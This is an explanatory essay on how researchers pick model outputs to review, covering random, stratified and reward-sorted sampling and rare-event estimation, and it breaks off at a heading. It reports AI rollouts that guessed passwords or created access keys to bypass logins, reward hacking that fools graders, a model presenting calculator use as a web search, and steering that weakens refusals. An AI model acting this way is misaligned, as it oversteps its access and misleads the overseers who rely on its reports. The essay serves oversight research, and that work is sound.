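# Choosing which model outputs to read: random, extreme-reward and checkpoint-difference sampling

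## Why outputs must be chosen, and what a choice can aim at

A language model in training or under test produces far more text than any team can read, so people who want to know what the model is doing must choose which outputs to read. An output is anything the model produced for one prompt or task. It may be a one-line reply or the long record of an agent, which is a model that works in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line until it finishes a task or gives up. The procedure for choosing outputs is called a selection rule. Some researchers pick outputs at random, and some pick those with the highest or lowest scores. Others compare the model with an earlier copy of itself, or have a second model read everything first and flag what looks odd.

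### Where the outputs come from

Much of this text comes from reinforcement learning, a stage of training that proceeds in steps. At each step, the model attempts every task in a batch several times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout, and the rollouts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. A grader then gives each rollout a number, called the reward. The grader may be a suite of software tests, a separate model trained to predict human preferences, a language model with a written rubric, or a person. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to make attempts like the well-rewarded ones more likely and attempts like the badly rewarded ones less likely, and the next step begins with the adjusted model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the sizes for one such run. At each step the model wrote 16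 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 rollouts, and each answer could be up to 32,768 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

The adjustment often rests on a comparison within a group of attempts at the same task. In the version that Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used to train a model on the board game Diplomacy, the program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own:

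A_i = R_i − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_K) / K

Here R_i is the reward of attempt i, K is the number of attempts in the group, and A_i sets the direction and strength of the push. An attempt with a reward of 3 in a group that averages 5 gets a push of −2, so training makes similar attempts less likely. The formula doesn't account for how an attempt earned its reward. If a model finds a way to pass the tests without doing the task, training reinforces that behavior along with legitimate solutions, and researchers call the result reward hacking. Training also pushes the model away from correct work when a grader marks that work as wrong. The average reward may not reveal either fault, which is one reason to read the rollouts.

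Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, calls them "snapshots". Evaluations, in which a model attempts tasks without learning from them, produce much the same kind of material as training. A transcript is the full record of one attempt, including the prompt, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and what the tools returned.

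### More than anyone can read

The Diplomacy study was a small, academic-scale project, but its two training runs of 25 steps each together produced 6,400 game records of about 50,000 tokens apiece. At roughly three words per four tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need two and a half hours to read one game. Reading the whole set would take some 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work.

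Evaluations can produce just as much text. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. Many of the transcripts are as long as a novel. In 2026, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where a model had reached the open internet during a test. An automatic first pass flagged 9.2 million, and even those went to a model for review. For its alignment assessment of Mythos 5.1, by contrast, Anthropic reports that experts read "hundreds of transcripts sampled by a variety of means".

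Summary scores leave out too much to replace reading the outputs. In the hacking exercises, AISI found one agent that refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another that set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. A pass rate counts both as failures, just as it would if the agents had lacked the skill. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read transcripts from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent plays an airline's customer-service desk, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. Those tasks had made the agents look much less reliable than they were. When the researchers excluded them, the average share of tasks that an agent could be expected to solve five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. Very low pass rates helped the researchers decide which tasks to suspect, but they needed the transcripts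 to establish what was wrong with those tasks.

### Discovery and measurement

People read outputs either to discover that a behavior exists or to estimate its prevalence, which is the share of all outputs that show it. These two purposes, discovery and measurement, are easy to confuse.

Anthropic's work on Mythos 5.1 included both. Fairly early in the training run, staff reviewing rollouts by hand noticed that some tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen rewarded destructive actions. A small fraction of the training tasks opened on a login page and supplied no password, so rollouts that guessed common passwords such as "admin123" earned higher rewards, as did a few that created new access keys to bypass the login. How the reviewers came to open those rollouts hardly matters for this finding, because the behavior was present and training was rewarding it. Anthropic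 then audited every environment of that type and removed about half of them from future runs.

The company needed a different method to measure cheating on coding tasks. It sampled rollouts at every training step and had another model judge whether each one contained cheating that was rewarded. On one large family of coding tasks, the rate was about 0.06% for Mythos 5.1, against 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. This comparison is useful only if the sampled rollouts are representative of the rest. A rate calculated from rollouts that staff had already noticed would have reflected what they found suspicious rather than how often the model cheated.

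A rule that suits discovery can therefore fail at measurement, and vice versa. Discovery may need only one clear case, so it helps to look where cases are likely to cluster. The more the search concentrates there, the better, provided the guess about where to look is right. Measurement requires the reader to know each output's chance of being picked. Giving every output the same chance is simplest, but it is a poor way to find anything rare. At a rate of 0.06%, or 6 in 10,000, someone who reads a few dozen rollouts at random will most likely see no rewarded cheating.

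The distortion from a lopsided search can be large. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, advise readers to oversample rare but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of a chatbot's conversations. If a reader follows this advice and fills half of a batch with crisis conversations, a fault that appears only in those conversations will be about ten times as common in the batch as in the whole collection. A reader who knows the 5% figure can correct for this by giving each crisis conversation less weight, but that isn't possible when conversations were picked on a hunch and there is no such figure.

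How much this matters depends on the claim that the reading has to support, which Kirgis and colleagues discuss in terms of the burden of proof. If the worry is that a coding agent deletes databases, a few confirmed incidents may be enough evidence, and the error to avoid is missing one. If the claim is that a habit is associated with success or failure, both missed cases and false alarms will bias the estimate. Kirgis and colleagues also recommend first calculating prevalence separately for successes and failures, because reward hacking that occurs almost entirely in failed attempts does little to inflate a score. Dubois and colleagues are stricter, holding that reading transcripts is necessary but cannot by itself establish rigorous evidence. That seems right for claims about prevalence, but it is too strong for the login pages, where a few rollouts and a look at the task were presumably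 enough to show that something was wrong.

### The rules on offer

Two published lists cover most of the selection rules in use. One is a section of the guide by Dubois and colleagues, who write mainly about evaluations. The other comes from Husain and Shankar (2025), in *How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, a page of advice for people who run AI products, which they revised in September 2026. ("Trace" is their word for a transcript.)

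Both lists include random reading, which in its simplest form gives every output the same chance of being read. Husain and Shankar warn that a small batch can miss rare cases. Reading by reward means opening the outputs with the highest or lowest scores. Dubois and colleagues would add outputs that barely passed or barely failed, and tasks on which repeated attempts scored very differently. Reading by length or format picks out outputs that are far longer or shorter than the rest, or that ended in an error or ran into a limit. It also picks out successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut. Husain and Shankar caution that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. A fourth rule uses a scanner, an automatic check by keyword or language model that runs over every transcript and flags some for a person to read. Scanners favor the kinds of problems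 their builders already knew about.

Husain and Shankar also list clustering and user feedback. Clustering groups outputs with similar content and takes a few from each group, so the results depend on how one defines similarity. Sampling by user feedback selects conversations that people complained about, which helps with a product but has no direct counterpart in most training runs. Husain and Shankar order their list from the most exploratory method to the most targeted. They suggest starting with the exploratory methods and relying more on specific signals as one learns what goes wrong, while keeping some random traces in every batch to look for failures that no current signal describes.

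Training offers two more rules that neither list names, perhaps because evaluators and product teams usually work with a finished model. A researcher can read the rollouts from just before and just after a sudden change in reward, or compare checkpoints by reading matched pairs, which are outputs for the same prompt from two versions of the model, side by side. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a study of training data for agents, used matched pairs to investigate why one source of tasks had produced the best results in reinforcement learning. Along with statistics on tens of thousands of rollouts, the study used 30 pairs of transcripts from each of two runs. Each pair had one transcript from before training and one from after it on the same task, and a language model judged which was better and described how the behavior differed.

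### An invented example

These rules can seldom be compared fairly on real training runs, because nobody knows everything the unread outputs contain. The discussion of each rule therefore uses the same invented example. A training run has produced 10,000 rollouts, and one person has time to read 60 of them carefully, which is the reading budget. That number is realistic. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, Husain and Shankar (2026) advise a team looking for errors to start with 100 varied traces and annotate at least the first 30 by hand. The rollouts contain five things worth finding, but the person reading them doesn't know this.

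| | Behavior | How common it is | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A verbal tic | 4% of outputs, up from 1% ten checkpoints earlier | Anywhere; unrelated to reward or length |
| B | An exploit that fools the grader | 30 rollouts | All among the 100 highest rewards |
| C | Correct work that the grader marks wrong | 200 rollouts | All among the 1,000 lowest rewards |
| D | Endless repetition of the same text | 50 rollouts | All among the 100 longest |
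| E | A harmful reply | 1 rollout | Ordinary reward, ordinary length |

A reader can discover B, C, D or E by opening and understanding a single rollout. The tic is different because a reader who sees an odd phrase once will probably read past it. The important change is that the phrase has become four times as common, which can only be seen by comparing outputs across checkpoints.

The example is also simpler than real cases. It puts each of B, C and D exactly where one of the rules would send the reader, but a real exploit may earn only a middling reward, and a real grader may mark good work down a little instead of failing it. The example also assumes that a careful reader will recognize a problem on opening the output, which is safe for endless repetition but optimistic for an exploit buried in 50,000 tokens of plausible work.

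## The case for reading at random

To read at random in the invented training run, the reader would number the 10,000 rollouts, let a computer draw 60 of the numbers, and read only those rollouts. Two easy mistakes are to take the first 60 rollouts in a log file, which probably all come from the same step of training, and to read all 16 attempts at each question, which would reach the limit of 60 within four questions.

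The strongest argument for random reading is that it requires no theory of what has gone wrong. Most other rules rest on a guess, for instance that a fault will raise the reward or make the output longer. If the guess is wrong, some outputs have no chance of being selected. Someone who reads only the outputs with extreme rewards or extreme lengths will never see the harmful reply E, whereas a random batch of 60 has a 0.6% chance of including it. A random batch can also be used to estimate how common a fault is, while reweighting can't correct a sample for outputs that could never have been selected. For the same reason, random reading is the only general way to find out what the other rules miss. A team that relies on a scanner, for instance, has to read a random sample of the transcripts that the scanner didn't flag.

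*How do I surface problematic traces for review beyond user feedback?* (Husain and Shankar, 2025) advises product teams to move on to stress tests if a random batch turns up few problems.

The best evidence comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They drew user messages uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT traffic, kept each conversation up to that message, and had the new model write the next reply. A language model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Nobody read the replies in bulk, so the study is evidence about how to choose outputs, not about how well people read them. The researchers compared this method with one that used real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the real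 rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The uniform sample correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of those cases, and the other method did so in 7.

Tests on difficult prompts can miss a change in real use or get its direction wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, replies in the category of violent wrongdoing fell from about 35 to 20 per 100,000 in real use, while the share of unsafe replies on the difficult prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%. Extremist content became more common in real use with the same release, but the difficult prompts produced none from either model. The uniform sample showed the correct direction for both changes. It would also have exposed a fault that nobody was tracking at the time, which an automated audit of the simulated replies found after the fact: GPT-5.1 had begun to use its browser as a calculator while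 presenting the step as a web search.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were on average no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, and the forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between their test setup and the real product. If they are right, those errors came from how they generated the replies, not from uniform selection. But a random sample can only represent the collection it comes from, and last month's conversations may be a poor guide to how people will use a more capable model.

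### What a random batch can rule out

Suppose that a share p of all outputs shows some behavior. A single random reading misses it with probability 1 − p, and n readings all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behavior at least once is therefore

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The number of readings n that gives a 95% chance of seeing a behavior at least once satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is almost exactly −3, and when p is small the denominator is close to −p, so n is roughly 3/p. The figures for the five behaviors in the invented run are as follows.

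| | Prevalence | Chance of at least one in 60 readings | Readings for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, verbal tic | 4% | 91% | about 75 |
| B, exploit | 0.3% | 17% | about 1,000 |
| C, correct work marked wrong | 2% | 70% | about 150 |
| D, endless repetition | 0.5% | 26% | about 600 |
| E, harmful reply | 0.01% | 0.6% | 9,500 |

The last row doesn't use the shortcut, which would give 30,000 readings when the collection has only 10,000 rollouts. Only one of those rollouts is a case, so a reader who reads none twice has to read 95% of the collection for a 95% chance of finding it. Anthropic measured rewarded cheating at 0.06% on one family of coding tasks, and at that rate the shortcut gives 5,000 readings. Random reading by hand is a reasonable way to come across A and C, but a bad way to look for the rest.

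The same equation also gives an upper bound on prevalence when a reader finds no cases. If n readings turn up none, prevalences above about 3/n are implausible, because a behavior that common would have appeared with a probability of at least 95%. After 60 clean readings the bound is 5%, so as many as 500 of the 10,000 rollouts could still have the fault. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is standard in drug safety, where a trial may end with no cases of a feared side effect, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. The 3 corresponds to 95% confidence and rises to about 4.6 at 99%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* argues that being free to choose the level can matter in small early studies.

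*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads a medical report of zero events to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. The same question applies when a reader of transcripts finds no faults. If a person recognizes a fault in only half of the outputs that contain it, the chance of noticing it in one randomly chosen output is p/2, and 60 readings that turn up no fault rule out only prevalences above 10%. The detection rate may be lower than half for an exploit deep in a long agent record.

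Williams and colleagues were similarly cautious in claiming that no new misbehavior had appeared with GPT-5.4. They had about 700,000 real replies, for which the rule of three would give a bound of 0.0004%. But they assumed that their automated audit would reliably notice a new type of misbehavior only after ten appearances, and they allowed for up to ten new types at once. These assumptions raised the bound to 0.00286%, or about 20 expected cases in the sample.

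Small batches also give imprecise estimates of how common a behavior is, even when they catch it. If the reader sees the tic in two of the 60 rollouts, the best estimate of its prevalence is 3.3%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4% to 12%. The estimate is unbiased, though, so the average over many repeated batches would approach the true prevalence.

### Sampling within strata

A reader who already knows something about the outputs can use it and still leave the final choice to chance. In stratified sampling, one splits the collection into groups, called strata, by task, type of user or length, and then draws at random within each. If the number of readings from each stratum is proportional to its size, the batch won't skip a large task through bad luck, and the plain average over the batch is still a fair estimate. One can also read more heavily in strata that look suspicious,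 as with the oversampled crisis conversations, and then give each stratum its proper weight back:

estimated prevalence = sum over all strata h of (N_h / N) × (x_h / n_h)

Here N is the number of outputs in the collection, N_h is the number in stratum h, n_h is the number the reader opened from that stratum, and x_h is the number of those opened outputs that showed the behavior.

The endless repetition, D, affects 50 of the 100 longest rollouts and none of the others. If the reader reads ten of the longest 100 and 50 of the remaining 9,900, about five of the ten long rollouts will show the fault. The raw share is 5 in 60, or 8.3%, which is far too high. The weighted estimate is 0.01 × 5/10 + 0.99 × 0/50, or 0.5%, which is correct. The chance of seeing the fault rises from 26% to more than 99%.

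This has a price in the other stratum. Each ordinary rollout in the batch now stands for 198 others of its kind, itself included, so a single odd one moves the estimate for the whole run by two percentage points. The rule of three holds within strata, just as drug regulators' statisticians can apply it within age groups, but with fewer readings behind it. Fifty clean readings among the ordinary rollouts leave room for a prevalence of 6% there. (Ten readings are too few for the shortcut. The exact bound after ten clean ones is 26%.)

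Stratifying helps a lot in this example because the fault is concentrated in a group that can be identified by length alone. It would not help with E, which has no such marker.

### Drawing rare behaviors on purpose

The usual objection to random reading is that the worst behaviors are rare, and reading more outputs won't fix that. Even when machines do the reading, there is a limit to how rare a behavior uniform sampling can detect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts this limit at about one case in 200,000 messages. By the formula above, a sample of a million conversations has only a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in ten million, so OpenAI keeps its targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

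Defenders of sampling have a reply. If the researcher can say what the behavior is, there is no need to wait for it, because the model can generate new outputs that show it. The difficulty is to get realistic ones. Write p(y) for the probability that the model produces output y, and S for the set of outputs that show the behavior. The total probability of the behavior is p(S). The target is then the behavior posterior, which is the model's own distribution restricted to S:

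p(y | S) = p(y) / p(S) if y is in S, and 0 otherwise

A sample from this distribution contains the behavior in the forms and proportions in which the model would produce it. The direct way to get one is rejection sampling, which means generating outputs and keeping only those with the behavior. This samples the distribution exactly, but each example takes 1/p(S) attempts on average, or 100,000 for a behavior with a probability of 10^-5.

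Importance sampling is cheaper. The researcher generates outputs from an altered model q that misbehaves more often, and corrects for the alteration with weights. With k outputs y_1 to y_k, and h(y) equal to 1 when y shows the behavior and 0 when it doesn't, the estimate is

p(S) ≈ (1/k) × sum over i of [p(y_i) / q(y_i)] × h(y_i)

If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write some harmful reply, that reply counts as a thousandth of a case. This is the same correction as in stratified sampling, and it has the same weakness. Reweighting can't account for harmful replies that the altered model can never write, so the estimate leaves them out.

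Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much a few ordinary samples can miss. They gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave a single answer in its most predictable mode. After 10,000 tries at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. To estimate such probabilities with fewer tries, the researchers sampled from a version of the model altered by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state as it writes. The vector they used weakens refusals. Their estimates matched the brute-force ones with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

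They also found that the estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the estimates for similar prompts. When another model reworded a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes in 25 ways, the estimate for Phi-4, a Microsoft model, rose from about one in a million for the original to 19% for the worst rewording. Estimating the risk over a whole population of users therefore still requires a good sample of prompts. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and any mistakes the automatic judge makes carry over into its estimates.

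A person who wants to understand a behavior needs examples to read as well as an estimate of p(S). *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which comes mainly from the AI research organization Transluce, tested how well current methods supply them. The team used a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to generate 50 million short responses to each of 20 ordinary user prompts, one billion in total. They labeled every response for seven behaviors that a text search can detect, such as profanity, a stray Chinese character or a mention of goblins. From these they built 21 tasks, each pairing one prompt with one behavior, with probabilities from about 10^-5 to 10^-1. They had hundreds of genuine examples for every task, so they could compare a method's output with those examples.

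Some methods add a system prompt or a steering vector without changing the model's weights, while others train a model on examples of the behavior. Xun and colleagues required at least 10% of a method's outputs to show the behavior, then scored the distance from the posterior in both directions. Forward divergence is the average of ln[p(y | S) / q(y | S)] over genuine examples, and is high when the method misses forms that the real behavior takes. Reverse divergence inverts the fraction and averages over the method's own examples, and is high when the method produces forms that the model would hardly ever produce. A perfect score is zero on both. They measured compute in inferences, where one inference is roughly one run of the model to write or score a response.

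No method approximated the posterior well using few inferences. The prompting and steering methods stopped improving at about 100,000 inferences, still far from the posterior. Plain fine-tuning on genuine examples kept improving and caught up with them at about a million, and almost none of the more elaborate training methods from earlier papers did better with the same number of inferences. In one task, the small model swears in about 6 of 100,000 responses when asked what "get sandbagged" means. A fine-tuned version that took 3.7 million inferences scored 3.1 forward and 4.3 reverse. The best single system prompt took 19,000 inferences and scored about 25 on both, so genuine examples were typically some 70 billion times less likely under that prompt than in the posterior. A sample of its output opened with an insult and ignored the question, and the steered model wrote gibberish containing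 a swear word. The genuine example explained the phrase and swore in passing.

The trade-off arises because an instruction to swear changes much else about a response, and training can correct for that only with genuine examples. Finding each example means running the original model many thousands of times, which is the computation everyone was trying to avoid. On the rarest tasks, the methods that learn from their own attempts often found too few successes to start learning. The prompting and steering methods also stayed far from the posterior on models of 27 and 31 billion parameters. All the methods did worse on two behaviors that need a judge to recognize, one of which was falsely claiming to have a physical body.

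This result is less discouraging than it sounds for someone who can read only 60 outputs. The swearing appears in 6 of every 100,000 responses, so rejection sampling would need about a million inferences to find 60 examples. That is less than a third of what the fine-tuned model required, and the examples would be exact samples. This is practical when a response is 50 tokens long and the model is tiny. Agent records of 50,000 tokens would require generating a thousand times as much text, from a model that needs far more compute to run.

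Sampling a behavior on purpose, as the reply to the objection proposes, requires defining S first. Random reading is attractive because the reader doesn't have to do this. The targeted methods can measure and illustrate a rare behavior only if somebody already suspects it.

### Climbing toward rare events, and forecasting them

When a behavior comes in degrees, researchers can estimate its probability in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied models that produce very long responses or repeat themselves. Their procedure starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that drew the longest responses, which sets a length cutoff. It then randomly changes those prompts, accepting a change only if the response stays above the cutoff, until there are 1,000 again. The next stage keeps the longest tenth of the new set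 and repeats the process. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the successive cutoffs were 492, 1,022 and 2,243 tokens, and after the third stage about 23% of the responses exceeded the target of 6,000. Because each stage keeps one tenth of the prompts, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about 2.3 in 10,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries, and the same number of random prompts would have produced less than one such response on average.

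The paper's headline figure, "as few as 200 evaluations", applies to cases in which at least one prompt in ten set off the behavior, and for those the researchers reported the result of plain random sampling. The rarer cases took 1,900 to 3,700 evaluations. The prompts are also artificial, since the procedure assembles them from a second model's vocabulary, and using a different second model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities are not estimates of prevalence in real use. The procedure also needs a graded measure of the behavior, and Xun and colleagues argue that most behaviors of interest have none. For example, an agent either tries to break into a website or doesn't.

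Forecasting stays closer to ordinary random sampling. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a random set of a few hundred queries. For each query, they calculate the probability p that the model gives a bad answer, which is much more informative than checking whether a single reply is bad. A thousand queries may produce no bad answers even though their probabilities of producing one differ enormously. They convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest score will rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit a line to the ten points and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

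In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 900 queries were used to forecast the worst among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all the sizes tested, 72% did. The main method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low make a model seem safer than it is. But the main method fits a line to only ten points, and it assumes that future queries will resemble the sampled ones, while people trying to break a model have every reason to send different ones. *Predicting rare LLM failures* adds that the straight line may reflect how much the prompts in a dataset vary in the harm they elicit, rather than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation, in which case the forecast depends on the mix of users as much as on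 the model.

It is too early to name a best estimator. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that, on small models, importance sampling beat a method that extrapolates from the model's internal numbers, and both beat naive sampling. *Predicting rare LLM failures* reports a method that does considerably better than importance sampling. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), the ranking of the methods depended on how one counted the resources they used.

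### Flaws that look harmless one at a time

Random reading has a second limit, which is that the reader can overlook a behavior that the sample contains. Of the five behaviors in the invented run, the verbal tic is the most likely to appear in a batch of 60, with two or three instances on average, but the reader will probably pass over all of them. Mentioning goblins, for example, is a real tic of OpenAI's models, but a single mention reads as a small joke.

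A second random batch, from ten checkpoints earlier, wouldn't help much either. It would probably contain no instances, and a reader comparing the two batches could easily attribute the difference between two or three instances and none to chance. A larger random sample would settle the matter, and a computer can quickly count a phrase across thousands of outputs, but someone must first know which phrase to count.

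## The case for reading the highest- and lowest-reward outputs

A random batch of 60 rollouts from the invented training run contains on average 0.2 cases of B, the exploit that fools the grader, and 1.2 of C, the correct work that the grader marks wrong. The chance that it includes any B is 17%. Sorting the rollouts by reward makes both easier to find. All 30 cases of B are among the 100 highest rewards, so the top 60 should hold about 18 of them. C makes up a fifth of the 1,000 lowest rewards, so the bottom 60 should hold about 12 cases. Smaller samples are also likely to find them. Ten rollouts drawn at random from the top 100 have a 98% chance of including B, and 20 from the bottom 1,000 have a 99% chance of including C.

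Sorting the rollouts takes almost no work, since the grader has already scored them all. But the example produces these figures only because it puts the faults at the extremes. The rule is worth following in practice if real graders' mistakes are concentrated there too.

### Why errors collect at the top

One can write the reward of a rollout as a sum:

R = V + E

V is the true quality of the work, on the grader's scale, and E is the grader's error, which is positive when the grader overrates the work. Suppose that E averages zero, that V and E are independent, and that both follow normal distributions (bell curves) with standard deviations s_V and s_E. A reader sees only that R has some value r, and wants to know how much of it to put down to error. Since V has nothing to do with E, the covariance of E with R is just s_E², while the variance of R is s_V² + s_E². For normal variables, the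 expected value of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance. This gives

expected E, given R = r: s_E² / (s_V² + s_E²) × (r − mean of R)

In a run with a mean reward of 50, s_V = 8 and s_E = 6, the fraction is 36 / (64 + 36), or 0.36. A rollout with a reward of 80 is 30 points above the mean, so the grader has probably overrated it by about 0.36 × 30 = 10.8 points, and its expected true quality is 69.2. The grader has no bias over the whole run. The errors at the top come only from sorting by reward, because a rollout is more likely to reach the top if the grader overrated it. Similarly, the grader has probably underrated a rollout with a reward of 20 by about the same amount.

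*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the matching formula for true quality and points out that if errors are like this, true quality always rises with reward. The top 60 outputs would have inflated grades but would still be the best in the run, so someone reading them for faults might find few.

The highest-reward outputs become much worse when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. A very high reward then most likely comes from one enormous error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of outputs above a reward cutoff approaches the average of all outputs as the cutoff rises. If the error instead has a light enough tail and quality has no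 upper limit, average quality above the cutoff grows without bound.

An exploit acts like a heavy tail because it is a rare, large error. Suppose that 30 of the 10,000 rollouts in the run above use a trick that adds 30 points. About 13 ordinary rollouts and 15 that use the trick score over 80, so the trick accounts for more than half of the rewards above 80. It accounts for nearly all of those above 90. A rollout that reached 90 with the trick also has a lower expected true quality than an ordinary rollout that scored 80 (56 versus 69).

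It is less clear how often real graders behave this way. Kwa and his co-authors looked at two open reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer) and found that the rewards mostly followed a bell curve, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also say that error and quality do not seem to be independent in practice. Graders that run code are probably more prone to large errors, since a program that exploits a flaw in the tests can go from no credit to full credit at once.

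A second reason to start with the highest-reward outputs is that training makes high-scoring behavior more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes how an error that is rare in the original model can become frequent once a procedure keeps whatever scores well. In one case, an automatic search tried new prompts for a system that had to find defects and explain them. One prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge scored highly, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. A reader who finds such a trick while only 30 rollouts use it can fix the grader before the trick becomes common.

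But the size of the push depends on the other attempts at the same task, so the raw reward can mislead. Under the group formula used in the Diplomacy runs, a rollout with a reward of 9 in a group that averages 9 gets no push, while one with a reward of 5 in a group that averages 1 gets a push of +4. Someone who sorted by raw reward would read the first rollout and might never reach the second. They would also fill the batch with easy tasks. It therefore makes sense to sort by the difference from the group average, or to take the best and worst few attempts from each task. Subtracting the average also removes any error that is the same for every attempt at a task. Wahi notes that a constant error doesn't change the ranking, so it doesn't harm selection.

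### Evidence from best-of-N selection

Best-of-N selection is a way to get better answers from a model without training it further. The model writes N answers to one prompt, and a reward model or other checker picks the one with the highest score. A reader who sorted N rollouts by reward would open this same answer first. Experiments that check the chosen answer against an independent measure of quality therefore show what to expect from the highest-reward outputs, and raising N shows what to expect at even higher rewards.

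Gao and his co-authors did the classic experiment. Human ratings were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then picked answers with the small models and scored the picks with the large one. They found that the gain in true score follows

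gain = d × (α − β × d), with d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Here d measures how much the picks differ from the model's ordinary answers, and α and β are constants that depend on the grader. The gain grows until d reaches α/(2β) and then shrinks, while the small model's score keeps rising. The researchers fitted this curve using N up to 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000.

Independent bell-curve noise would never make quality fall as reward rises, so the decline means that real errors are not that kind of noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike anything in the small model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

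More recent experiments check outputs against exact answers instead of using a second reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), Yu, Wu and Block had a small Llama model answer each question up to 512 times and used an open reward model to select one answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of the selected answer peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers per question. On the varied reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Someone who read only the top-scored answers to those tasks would have seen almost nothing but wrong answers.

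Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when this happens. They treat the pick as a contest between the best-scored correct answer and the best-scored wrong one. If both kinds of scores follow bell curves, the average score decides the contest when N is small, but the spread decides it when N is large. Wrong answers with a lower average and a wider spread catch up at roughly

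N* = exp[ (m_c − m_w)² / (2 × (s_w − s_c)²) ]

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct answers (c) and wrong ones (w). Suppose that correct answers score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, they catch up at about 260 answers. If theirs is 1.1, the crossover lies beyond 10^21 answers, and in practice correct answers stay ahead.

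The researchers then scored 10,000 answers to each problem, for 2,878 problem-model pairs, using six current reward models. Correct answers had a higher average reward, but the rewards of wrong answers often had a wider spread. That spread can make wrong answers common among the highest-reward outputs, though how far into the high-reward tail one has to go to see this varies enormously between reward models.

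One fair objection is that high-scoring outputs are usually better than the rest, which is why people use best-of-N selection. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that properly tuned best-of-N is an optimal way to produce answers that win pairwise comparisons, though they agree that it remains open to reward hacking. An experiment on simulated robot arms shows how both can be true. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a simulator with deliberate errors to choose among up to 75 candidate movements. Over all 60 tasks, the share of attempts that finished safely still rose from 43.8% with no selection to 47.0% with 75 candidates. But when they picked only movements that the faulty simulator rated as safe, unsafe picks rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

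Reading the highest-reward rollouts can reveal faults even when most of them are fine. If only one in ten contained an exploit, a reader who read 60 would find at least one exploit more than 99% of the time.

### What low rewards reveal

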